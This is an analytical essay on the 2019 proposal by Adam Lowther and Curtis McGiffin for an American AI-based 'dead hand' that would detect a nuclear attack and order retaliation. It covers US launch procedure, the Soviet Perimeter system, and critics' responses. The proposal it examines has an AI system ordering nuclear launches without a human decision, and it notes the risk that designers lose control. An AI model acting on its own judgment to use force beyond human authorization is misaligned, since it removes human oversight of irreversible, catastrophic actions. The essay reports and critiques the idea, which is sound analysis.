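# The 2019 Proposal for an American Automated Nuclear Retaliation System

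## How a US nuclear launch is ordered, and what a dead hand does

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States may need an artificial intelligence system that could detect a nuclear attack, choose a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. Their reason was that newer weapons fly faster or are harder to see coming, so leaders have less time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it. They called this "attack-time compression." Specialists in arms control and nuclear command objected, and the head of the Pentagon's AI center publicly rejected the idea.

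A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. The proposal took its model from the Soviet Union, which put such a system, called Perimeter, into service in the 1980s. Western writers usually call Perimeter the Dead Hand. The United States never built a counterpart, but for about a decade during the Cold War its commanders held standing orders that could have had much the same effect.

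### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power, known as sole authority, to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The president may ask for advice but doesn't have to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

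The 2019 dispute concerns the case in which the military alerts the president to a possible attack, though a president could also start the process. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of large rocket engines almost as soon as missiles leave the ground. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Later in the flight, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missiles and estimate where they will land.

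Officers then have to decide whether the data indicate an attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this work into four steps. Sensors collect the raw reports (surveillance), and analysts combine them with intelligence (correlation). Staff check the automated displays by speaking to the sensor sites (warning). Commanders then judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment). They look for support from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar, because whatever causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls this dual phenomenology. For North America, the assessment also formally includes the NORAD commander's own judgment of whether the sensor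 information is valid. However, Knight-Boyle points out that a president under severe time pressure could order a launch before the radars have reported anything.

If the officers' confidence is high enough, they bring the president into an emergency conference with whichever senior advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command would probably present the options. These come from the "Black Book," a set of strike plans that planners and lawyers have worked through beforehand. A military aide carries it in a briefcase, the "football," wherever the president goes. Jimmy Carter found the original too dense to use quickly, so the military simplified it, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of the prepared options, ask planners to prepare a small new strike, or wait for the missiles to land before deciding. Analysts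 estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose in the worst case.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit." The code proves to the command center that the speaker is the president, but does not itself launch any weapons. The center turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with those on sealed cards in their safes.

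In the missile fields, five crews of two officers control a squadron of fifty missiles. Each crew votes to launch by entering the plan and turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. On a submarine, the captain and three other officers reportedly have to take part. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

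Machines already do much of the detection, filtering, display and encryption in this chain, but no launch can happen unless a person takes a deliberate step to order it. Officials call this having a human in the loop. Several people take such steps. The crews and the command center mostly check that an order is genuine, and only the president decides whether to retaliate.

### Keeping the president connected

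The president learns of an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons through a system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises sensors, communication links, command posts, procedures and people. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sum up its task in the "always/never" rule, which requires that a presidential order always get through and be executable, and that no weapon ever go off by accident or without that order. The two requirements conflict because every lock and check added to serve "never" could fail and block a presidential order. Building a dead hand means favoring "always."

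The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that NC3 contains 250 separate systems. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, puts the number at up to 160, depending on who does the counting, and describes a tangle that grew as the Air Force added a new network for each new requirement. The "thick line" is the everyday layer of NC3, which serves the president and the forces in peacetime and through a crisis. The "thin line" is the smaller, hardened layer that has to keep working during and after a nuclear attack. It was built for the Cold War's worst cases. Harvey (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, observes that those cases have not gone away, and he makes repairing the thin line one of two priorities for modernization.

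If fixed command posts are destroyed, aircraft take over much of their work. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying headquarters for the president and secretary of defense, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B can relay orders to submerged submarines through a long trailing antenna. Its crew can also launch the land-based Minuteman missiles if the missiles' control centers are out of action.

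Planners feared decapitation, an attack that aims to kill the leaders who can order retaliation or to cut their links to the forces. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains that fear of such a Soviet strike led the United States to build the airborne posts and alternate headquarters under mountains. He lists what remains exposed, including important command sites clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, and the early-warning satellites, which John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets."

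Decapitation threatens command of the weapons, but the weapons themselves may survive. A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and the United States spreads its forces over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles partly for this reason. Larsen credits all three with a guaranteed second strike. That overstates what the land-based missiles can guarantee, because their silos are in known places. Knight-Boyle describes them as sitting ducks that a president might feel compelled to launch before they are destroyed. Hays ranks the submarines as the most survivable of the three but the hardest to reach by radio in wartime.

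The vulnerability of the silos is the main reason for a further option, launch under attack, which means launching after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. The Congressional Research Service and most participants in the 2019 debate use the term this way. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and reserves "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations. The president is not obliged to launch under attack and can instead ride out the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive.

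### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

Soviet planners also feared decapitation, and they developed Perimeter in response. Moscow has never published a technical description, so outsiders rely on people who worked on the system or interviewed those who did. Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former missile launch officer, described it in the *New York Times* in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who had helped develop it, gave a fuller account in a 2003 book on nuclear command and was a principal source for David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

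According to Yarynich and Hoffman, Perimeter lies dormant in peacetime. The leadership switches it on in a crisis, when it has reason to fear a surprise attack, and this gives advance permission for retaliation. Sensors then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil: ground tremors, flashes of light, radiation, and jumps in air pressure. If they detect none, nothing further happens.

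If the sensors register explosions, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command. A working link suggests that someone entitled to order retaliation is still alive, so the decision stays with that person. If the links are dead, the system acts on the earlier permission and passes launch authority to a small team of duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker.

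Those officers can fire the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly across the country, they broadcast the launch order to any surviving nuclear forces. By most accounts, the land-based missiles would launch on receiving the signal, without any action by their crews. The Soviet military tested the sequence in November 1984, when a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar range in southern Russia sent the order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched. Perimeter went on duty early the next year.

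Accounts differ on whether the Soviet system could launch without the officers in the bunker. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that it could launch the whole force based on readings of light, radiation and overpressure, even with every command center destroyed. Popular accounts of a "doomsday machine" follow that version. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer whom the same team interviewed, said that engineers had designed a fully automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. Hoffman also reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but chose one that left the last step to officers.

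The semi-automatic account has the better support. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, and Surikov's story of a rejected design would explain where the fully automatic account came from. Korobushin may have been describing the design that Akhromeyev refused, or only the stages before and after the bunker, which are automatic. But the evidence is mostly the memories of a few men, with few documents to support them, and it concerns the 1980s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. No public evidence establishes whether later upgrades have changed the officers' role.

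The human step might also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output even against other evidence, and expects it to be worst under time pressure and extreme stress. Officers sealed in a bunker would have been under extreme stress and would have known little about the outside world except what Perimeter's own instruments reported. Unlike an automatic relay, though, they could have hesitated to launch.

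### What the United States built instead

American engineers automated several related military tasks during the Cold War. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, began defending against Soviet bombers in the late 1950s. It was one of the first computer networks and, according to Cortino and Murphy, connected the centers that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighter aircraft. Its computers used radar data to track aircraft and helped steer interceptors toward them. Air defense officers decided what to engage, and the network had no part in ordering retaliation against the Soviet Union.

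The Emergency Rocket Communications System, which dates from 1961, looks much more like Perimeter. It also put a radio transmitter on a missile so that a launch order could reach the forces after normal links had failed. But the American system had no sensors to detect explosions and no test of whether the leadership was alive. A crew had to receive a valid order, load the message and fire the missile, which then broadcast the order that people had already given. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

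Of the three projects, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment came closest to the artificial intelligence in the 2019 proposal. This Pentagon research project of the late 1980s tried to use the AI of its day to rewrite nuclear strike plans during a war, as reconnaissance found targets that had survived or moved. People would still have had to approve the plans and carry them out. Across the three projects, machines helped guide interceptors, relay orders and choose targets, but none launched a nuclear weapon without a human decision or was meant to.

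A closer American counterpart to the dead hand was predelegation, which gave commanders written authorization in advance to use nuclear weapons. Dwight Eisenhower began the practice because warning of an attack was poor and a president's order might arrive too late. His first authorization, in 1956, covered air defense against bombers. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John Kennedy that under these rules a subordinate "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative."

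From 1957 to 1968, as Knight-Boyle recounts from declassified files, standing orders code-named "Furtherance" called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response was automatic only in the sense that officers had instructions to carry it out; no computer was involved. The orders also fixed the targets before anyone knew who had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a White House meeting urged Lyndon Johnson to revise the orders, and he did.

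Later presidents withdrew this authority. Knight-Boyle dates the last formal predelegation to 1992 and notes that until 1997 submarine crews still had the technical ability to launch without a code from outside. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her the change came from a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits." Better warning and communications also helped by removing much of the original reason for delegating.

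Hays writes that if ground command posts fail, the senior officer aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing down national command authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that officer could decide to retaliate or could only relay a surviving civilian leader's decision.

### Three ways to retaliate without a president

These cases yield three designs, which the dispute over the 2019 proposal often runs together under the one name of "dead hand."

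In a **human launch after detonation under delegated authority**, nuclear weapons have exploded, the president is dead or out of contact, and officers authorized in advance decide whether to fire. If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, Perimeter belongs in this category, despite the machinery that operates before and after the bunker crew's decision. Britain's version uses almost no machinery. Each prime minister writes sealed "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, who open them if they lose all contact with the government. Hays finds no public evidence of similar letters aboard American submarines.

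**Post-detonation automatic launch** removes the bunker officers from the decision. A machine orders a launch once sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost. Surikov says Akhromeyev rejected this design. A mistaken launch would require a false reading of explosions and a loss of contact at the same time, which is unlikely, though a single large accident or a cyberattack might cause both. The system cannot launch missiles that the attack has already destroyed in their silos, so it depends on a second-strike capability.

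In **warning-triggered automatic launch**, a machine orders a launch when its sensors indicate incoming weapons, before any detonation. This would let the silo missiles launch before they could be destroyed, and the machine would not need the ten minutes a president would have to decide. The system Lowther and McGiffin describe, which detects an attack and orders the response, could work this way, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions. No country is publicly known to have built a warning-triggered system. The machine would act before any warhead had landed to confirm the sensors' report.

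## What Lowther and McGiffin proposed

When Lowther and McGiffin published *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* on August 16, 2019, both taught nuclear command to the Air Force. Adam Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute and taught courses on deterrence, the history of NC3, and attack assessment, which is judging whether sensor reports mean an attack. He had earlier held nuclear policy posts in the federal government. Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology and a retired colonel who had spent 17 years in the nuclear forces. They wrote in their own names and noted that they did not speak for the Department of Defense or the universities where they taught. Air University, the Air Force's school for professional military education, reposted the article on its website, but the proposal was never the Air Force's.

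### The argument

Lowther and McGiffin don't number their steps, and they move back and forth between weapons, history and policy. Put in order and in its strongest form, the argument is this:

1. Deterrence holds only while Russia and China believe that the United States would detect a nuclear attack and answer it with devastating force.
2. To answer, American leaders have to detect the attack, decide on a response, and direct the forces to carry it out before the attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications.
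3. New Russian and Chinese weapons fly so fast, or stay hidden for so long, that leaders may soon have too little time for all of this.
4. Russia and China will not give up these weapons, and the current American modernization plan does not win back the lost time.
5. A president could decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system could then detect an attack, select the approved response and send the order much faster than people could.

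Therefore, the United States may need to develop such a system.

The first premise is ordinary deterrence theory. The second requires the order to go out before the attack has done its damage. Some critics reject this premise because the country could retaliate hours later if enough submarines survived and could still receive an order. Lowther and McGiffin doubt that communications would keep working. Planners expect the thin line, the hardened layer of NC3, to lose capacity gradually under blast, electromagnetic pulse and cyberattack, but the authors think the assumptions behind that expectation may be out of date. They also foresee "confusion and paralysis" among leaders who receive a mix of true and false reports over a damaged network.

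Lowther and McGiffin spend much of the article defending the third premise. They acknowledge that warning time has been shrinking for decades. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile needs about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. The United States responded with better sensors, and its leaders stayed confident that they could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin think leaders can no longer assume this. They write that over the previous decade Russia had concentrated on weapons that are difficult to detect, and they name the Kalibr-M and Kh-102 cruise missiles, the Poseidon underwater drone and the Avangard glide vehicle.

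Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that travels at more than five times the speed of sound. A ballistic missile carries it up and releases it to glide through the atmosphere at close to twenty times the speed of sound. It can maneuver as it glides, so the defender may not learn its target until the last seconds. A hypersonic cruise missile, by contrast, is powered for its whole flight. Rich Moore, a RAND Corporation engineer whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, says such a missile might strike six minutes after launch. Critics dispute how much these weapons shorten the time a president has to respond.

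Lowther and McGiffin consider stealthy cruise missiles the more immediate danger because Russia already has them. Most cruise missiles fly slower than sound, but they avoid radar by flying low, behind terrain and along indirect routes. Ships, submarines, aircraft and trucks can all launch them, and one Russian company sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Several missiles fired together could arrive from different directions. Lowther and McGiffin warn that an enemy might use them in a first wave against command posts and communication links, before the main attack.

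A fast missile leaves fewer minutes between detection and impact, so deciding sooner would help. Deciding sooner doesn't help with a stealthy missile, which delays detection itself, because no procedure, human or automatic, can start until a sensor has picked something up. An AI system would therefore have to detect attacks better as well as decide faster, and Lowther and McGiffin hope it could do both.

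Lowther and McGiffin consider the planned land-based missile and the new air-launched cruise missile necessary, but they point out that replacing old weapons with newer versions gives the president no extra time. They also reject the views of those they call "nuclear minimalists," who oppose both programs. They do not think the country can count on foreseeing threats, since neither the intelligence agencies nor Washington's experts predicted Russia's invasion of Crimea.

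The fifth premise contains the proposal. At present, sensors and officers detect an attack, the president decides on a response, and the command center sends the order to the forces. Lowther and McGiffin find it "easily conceivable" that the lack of time will change this sequence. The president would decide before any attack which response should follow which kind of attack, and the AI would then detect the attack and order the forces to carry out the chosen response.

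Planners prepare the options in the president's Black Book long before a crisis, but the president now decides after a warning whether to use any of them, and which. Under the proposal, both choices would be set in advance as rules for the machine to apply. The machine would still have to judge what kind of attack was under way before it could match a response to it. If a president had approved one strike for an attack on missile silos and a much larger one for an attack on cities, the machine would have to tell the two attacks apart while the weapons were in flight. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that some of these weapons hide their targets until the last seconds.

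The Furtherance orders also set the American response in advance, and an AI that could tell a small attack from a large one would at least be more discriminating than those orders. But the orders took effect only if the president had died or disappeared, and Lowther and McGiffin do not set that condition for their system.

Even if all five premises are true, they support only the claim that the United States "may need" the system. To show that it should build the system, Lowther and McGiffin would have to show that the other remedies are worse. They describe three alternatives but never rank them.

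### The four options

One remedy is a second-strike capability that is harder to destroy. The United States would plan to absorb a surprise attack and decide on its response afterward, so speed would matter much less. It could, for example, put the new land-based missile (then called the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, now Sentinel) on trucks and trains instead of in the old Minuteman silos. Lowther and McGiffin admit that this option means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to the arsenal and to NC3. It would also overturn a modernization plan that they expect to cost $494 billion over ten years. Launching American missiles sooner would not stop the ones already on their way, so the deaths are not really specific to this option.

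Lowther and McGiffin's next option is preemption. The United States would invest in strategic warning, which is intelligence that an adversary is preparing to attack, as opposed to the tactical warning that sensors give after a launch. It would also adopt a policy of striking first based on that intelligence. They write that "kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They concede that this is "antithetical to American values" but think it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. They do not consider what would happen if the intelligence were wrong, even though their article has just faulted American intelligence for failing to foresee Russia's seizure of Crimea.

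The United States could also put its adversaries under the same time pressure. It could station ground-launched cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near their borders, and put its new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing would then have as few minutes to respond as the president, and Lowther and McGiffin hope they would find this intolerable enough to negotiate. They cite as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of such missiles. The United States had withdrawn from that treaty two weeks before the article appeared. Lowther and McGiffin admit that fear of surprise attack can itself be destabilizing, and that if a single power such as China refused to negotiate, the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

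The fourth option is an NC3 system based on artificial intelligence, which Lowther and McGiffin say "could overcome the attack-time compression challenge." They acknowledge mostly technical drawbacks: the system would be hard to build, AI fails often, and the designers might lose control of it.

Most of these options differ in when the president must decide. A stronger second strike would let the president wait until the warheads have landed, while preemption requires a decision before the adversary has launched anything. The AI system requires the earliest decision, possibly before a crisis begins, when the president would know the least about the attack it is meant to answer. Putting adversaries under equal time pressure does not change when an American president decides. It could make the problem worse for years before any treaty made it better, because adversaries with less time might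 also be quicker to launch.

### What the AI would do

Lowther and McGiffin write less about the AI than about the missiles. Their one example of how the system might function is Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas, a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program aimed to develop software that recognizes how separate events, reported in news and other media, fit together into a larger pattern, or schema. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that similar software could combine the events of a nuclear attack, with their timing and context, and quickly propose responses. The DARPA program itself was research into understanding events and did not involve launching weapons.

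Lowther and McGiffin distinguish a "general" AI that learns and adapts from a "narrow" one that does limited analysis and decision-making. They reasonably expect the general kind to be much harder to build. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself many times, but nobody can fight repeated nuclear wars to train a machine. So they lean toward a narrow system, and think AI is best suited to helping people detect an attack and work out which planned option best meets criteria set by programmers. They don't explain how programmers would turn a president's intentions into those criteria. In an automatic system, the criteria would be the president's decision, and any gap between what the president meant and what the programmers wrote would show up only when the machine applied them.

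Lowther and McGiffin write that AI used as a helper might ease the time problem "to a small degree," but that the problem would remain fundamental because the president would have at most six minutes to decide. Yet a paragraph earlier they state that an AI-based system could overcome it. The two claims are compatible only if they concern different systems. An AI that advises the president would speed up the staff work but still leave the president to choose in whatever minutes remain, while an automatic system would carry out a choice made in advance and would not need those minutes. Lowther and McGiffin never separate the two, which led to some of the later dispute over what they meant. But if their third premise is right and the minutes are too few, only the automatic system would solve the problem they describe.

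Lowther and McGiffin say AI can process large amounts of information quickly and weigh alternatives without emotion. They also quote Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who says machine learning could help nuclear forces by improving early warning, assisting human analysts, protecting against cyberattacks, and strengthening air defense and jamming. None of these uses involves a machine choosing or ordering a nuclear strike, so the quotation supports AI as an adviser much better than it supports an automatic system.

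Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge AI's limits in general terms. They write that it is "no panacea," that its failures are numerous, and that readers should not dismiss the experts who fear that designers cannot control what they make. They also recall that earlier American leaders kept a human in the loop because a system failure would have had such dramatic consequences. But they never discuss the most obvious way for a system that orders nuclear strikes to fail, which is a false alarm in which it detects an attack that is not happening and responds to it.

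### What would trigger a launch

Despite their article's title, Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that would launch automatically on warning of an attack. They make this clearest when they compare it with Perimeter. They write that it would be much more than a "dead man" switch because it would determine the response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat," meaning weapons that had not yet landed.

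Their argument also makes little sense unless the machine would launch before impact. They write entirely about the minutes before impact, and a machine that waited for explosions would not need to save any of that time. The article treats absorbing the attack and retaliating later as a separate alternative to the AI system. They never make the machine's launch depend on the leadership being dead or silent, which is the defining condition of a dead hand.

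Lowther and McGiffin may have meant the system to respond only after an attack. Their conclusion mentions the ability to direct "a second strike," which normally means retaliation after absorbing an attack. They also never specify what would trigger the system or explain whether anyone could stop it once it had begun. A version that waited for detonations would address the fear that an attack could kill the country's leaders before they ordered retaliation, but it would not help a president who has six minutes to decide how to respond.

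If Yarynich and Hoffman describe Perimeter correctly, leaders switch it on only in a crisis, and it just helps to launch whatever weapons remain. The AI system, by contrast, would presumably have to run all the time to catch a surprise attack. It would also act before any explosion and select among several responses.

The two systems would also put opposite pressures on a leader. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the Soviet dead hand was a way to relieve leaders of the pressure to "use or lose" their weapons when warning of an American attack was ambiguous. A leader who trusts Perimeter can wait when a warning is uncertain, because retaliation will follow even if the attack is real and kills the leader. A warning-triggered system has to classify an ambiguous warning as an attack or a false alarm within minutes, and it launches if it classifies the warning as an attack.

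Lowther and McGiffin themselves contrast the systems, but their account of Perimeter makes it look like a closer precedent than it was. They quote Hoffman's description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order, but leave out the officers in the bunker who, in Hoffman's account, took the last step. They also treat SAGE, the American air defense network, as an early attempt to bring AI into NC3. SAGE had no part in ordering nuclear retaliation, and neither system ever did what they propose.

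### Whether they recommended it

Readers have disagreed from the start about what Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. The technology site Futurism took the same view, running a piece by Tangermann under the headline *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a rebuttal in *War on the Rocks*, more cautiously took them to argue that the United States should consider fielding such a system.

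Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, still take the stronger reading. They cite Lowther and McGiffin as arguing that America needs a dead hand of its own, and attribute that argument to fear of decapitation. This fits the title of Lowther and McGiffin's article better than its text, which uses the word "decapitation" once, for a risk of riding out an attack. Lowther and McGiffin do fear strikes on command posts, but their main worry is that leaders who are alive and in contact will run out of time.

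Lowther and McGiffin have a good defense, on wording alone, against the charge that they firmly advocated the system. They write that the United States "may need" it and that it "may be necessary." They present it as one of four options, and in the conclusion they write that the choice among the options "is not our primary concern." They say they want both sides of the debate over nuclear weapons to face the loss of decision time.

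The structure of Lowther and McGiffin's article counts against them. Its title flatly states a need. They introduce the AI system in the third paragraph as something that might preserve deterrence, well before they mention any alternative. The section leading up to the options is headed "An Automated Solution." When they discuss the options, they sum up the other three as having drawbacks, then present AI as the approach that could overcome the problem. They cover AI's own drawbacks later and in less detail.

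O'Brien's wording fits best. Lowther and McGiffin asked the United States to consider the AI system seriously and arranged their case in its favor, but they did not advise building it. Field and Tangermann changed "may need" to "want," an easy mistake because the article's title has no "may" in it. The difference matters little for judging the idea, since a system proposed for serious consideration faces the same objections as one that is recommended.

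### Lowther's reply

Lowther (2019) answered the critics on October 4 in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He signed the piece alone, though he writes "we" for most of it. By then he had become a professor at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, and he again said that he was not speaking for the government.

Lowther's main complaint is that critics turned the article into a straw man and "burned [it] at the stake for heresy." He says he and McGiffin chose a provocative title to draw readers to an often overlooked subject, and that their argument was far more nuanced than the title. He particularly objects to the joke that they wanted to hand nuclear decisions to something like an Amazon Echo voice assistant. He says AI was only one of four alternatives to the current plan, and that they offered all four to draw attention to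 a growing problem.

The complaint is fair as far as the Echo goes, and fair to anyone the headlines misled. But Lowther restates the idea that critics found alarming, and names the new sequence "decide-detect-direct." He writes that AI will play a role in that change if it comes. At one point he calls the system "artificial intelligence-informed," which suggests an advisory role, but elsewhere he keeps the original "artificial intelligence-based." The softer label does not match the sequence he describes, because an advisory system would not require the president to decide before the attack.

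The reply also supports reading the system as one that launches on warning. Lowther defines attack-time compression as the loss of time to detect, decide and direct before an adversary's weapons strike American targets. He wants leaders to be able to finish all three steps before NC3's thick and thin lines have both failed. A machine that waited for explosions would start only after the first weapons had struck.

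Lowther adds that designing courses for the Air Force NC3 Center left him and McGiffin unsure that even a modernized system would give leaders enough time. He cites a study by the retired general David Deptula, the former Air Force acquisition chief William LaPlante and the analyst Robert Haddick, who concluded that NC3 had suffered from benign neglect and that deterrence could not be guaranteed without large-scale modernization. The study is good support for his claim that NC3 needs work, but as he describes it, it gives no reason to automate the decision to launch.

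Lowther writes that the original article was for people who already favor modernization and know little about NC3. He says it was never meant to convert arms control advocates, whom he describes as wanting smaller nuclear forces and less spending on them. This explains why the article does so little to address objections from outside its intended audience, but those objections remain unanswered.

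The reply devotes much more space than the original to the argument from competition with Russia and China. Lowther argues that both countries are investing heavily in military AI and that moral qualms won't restrain either of them. He says rivalry with them may force the United States to adopt technologies that its current leaders confidently rule out, because fear and self-interest usually outweigh morality. He wants the United States to adopt them first, and quotes the racing driver in a Will Ferrell comedy to support the point.

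This argument combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that the United States should lead in military AI generally, and many people who oppose an automatic launch system would agree. The second is that competition will push the United States into automating its nuclear response. Lowther predicts this but offers little evidence for it. He names no Russian or Chinese program that would let an AI order a nuclear strike. Even if one existed, it would not shorten American warning time, since a missile takes the same time to arrive whether a person or a machine launches it. In the original argument, the time pressure came from the speed and stealth of the weapons, which automating first would not change.

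His argument about the pace of technology is stronger. He grants that AI in 2019 had serious limits but denies that the same limits would hold in one, five or ten years, and he compares the progress he expects to the Apollo program. He adds that humans make mistakes too, and any AI would need the same layers of protection that have guarded against human error. Seven years later, Schwartz and Horowitz write that recent advances could easily make a state's claim to have automated its launch decisions seem technically credible. They still urge NATO countries not to automate those decisions, citing the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias.

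Lowther ends by writing that the choice between an AI-based system and something else is a decision for the coming decade, once several technologies have matured. He and McGiffin returned to the subject in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever," which War on the Rocks published on March 28, 2024.

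## What the critics defended instead

None of the leading critics wanted a machine to order a nuclear launch, but they agreed on little else. They disputed whether leaders really had less time to respond to an attack, and how much AI the rest of NC3 should contain. The second question mattered more in practice, because the Pentagon was about to rebuild NC3 and would have to choose software for it whether or not anyone built a dead hand.

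### A decision aid but not a decision-maker

The fullest rebuttal came from O'Brien, an analyst and historian of weapons of mass destruction. He thinks Russia's new weapons barely change the danger to American leaders, and he would reject an automated system even if they changed it greatly. But he begins with a case for AI. The military and the intelligence agencies collect far more data than they can read. He cites a 2014 finding that the Navy used as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors gathered, and that only about a fifth of what its analysts could retrieve was relevant to their task. The CIA's inspector general had complained of the same problem in 1966.

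O'Brien's main example comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula. The base stored nuclear warheads, and civilian cargo ships rarely docked there. Later photographs showed the same ship unloading in Cuba just before the crisis. Together the pictures were strong evidence that warheads had reached the island, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963. In the meantime American commanders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba. He thinks software that linked such reports almost at once would make crises safer. He adds that warning systems exist as much to reassure leaders that no attack is coming as to alert them to one.

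The example supports a use of AI quite unlike the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. O'Brien argues that AI should be a "decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself." Here, software would have shown two photographs to an analyst, who could then have spent days checking them against other evidence. The example looks somewhat stronger in hindsight, because a program able to pick out the *Aleksandrovsk* would presumably have picked out many harmless ships too, and O'Brien doesn't discuss how analysts would cope with those. Still, an analyst who wrongly suspects a cargo ship can correct the mistake.

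Farabaugh (2019), in *Bad Idea*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, grants that Lowther and McGiffin's diagnosis "may be correct" but argues that their prescription is wrong. Half of O'Brien's argument depends on Russian missiles being less dangerous than Lowther and McGiffin fear, but none of Farabaugh's does. He relies on past false alarms that people caught, and on the mistakes AI was still making at much easier tasks.

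One of those mistakes raises a problem that any automatic system would face. In a test of Amazon's facial recognition software, the program wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, which is the minimum confidence score for reporting a match. The company recommended 95 percent for police work. Farabaugh asks whether 95 or 99 percent would be acceptable for nuclear weapons but doesn't answer, and there may be no good answer. For a given detector, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real attacks. Somebody would have to decide how large a risk of an unprovoked nuclear strike the country should accept in return for a faster response.

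CSIS's *Bad Idea* condemns "integrating" AI with NC3 in its title, but its text allows that AI could monitor facilities that hold nuclear material, defend against cyber intrusions, and even support decisions "under certain circumstances." AI might help collect data from early-warning satellites but be useless for securing radio links. Farabaugh never specifies when AI could support decisions, and later critics thought specifying this was the hard part.

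### Where machine learning belongs

In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener argue that the debate over whether to let AI into NC3 was already out of date, because both superpowers had put the AI of the day into their early-warning systems during the Cold War. They write that the useful question is "where, to what extent, and at what risk." Reiner had worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council staff and ran Technology for Global Security, a San Francisco Bay Area think tank where Wehsener was a research analyst.

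They tried to identify where in NC3 deep learning might be used. Deep learning trains layered networks to recognize patterns in data instead of following rules written by programmers. Estimates of the number of systems in NC3 ranged from 107 to 240, and they could identify about 99 from unclassified sources. After interviewing specialists in AI and NC3, they concluded that about 39 percent of the 99 were plausible candidates for deep learning during the coming modernization.

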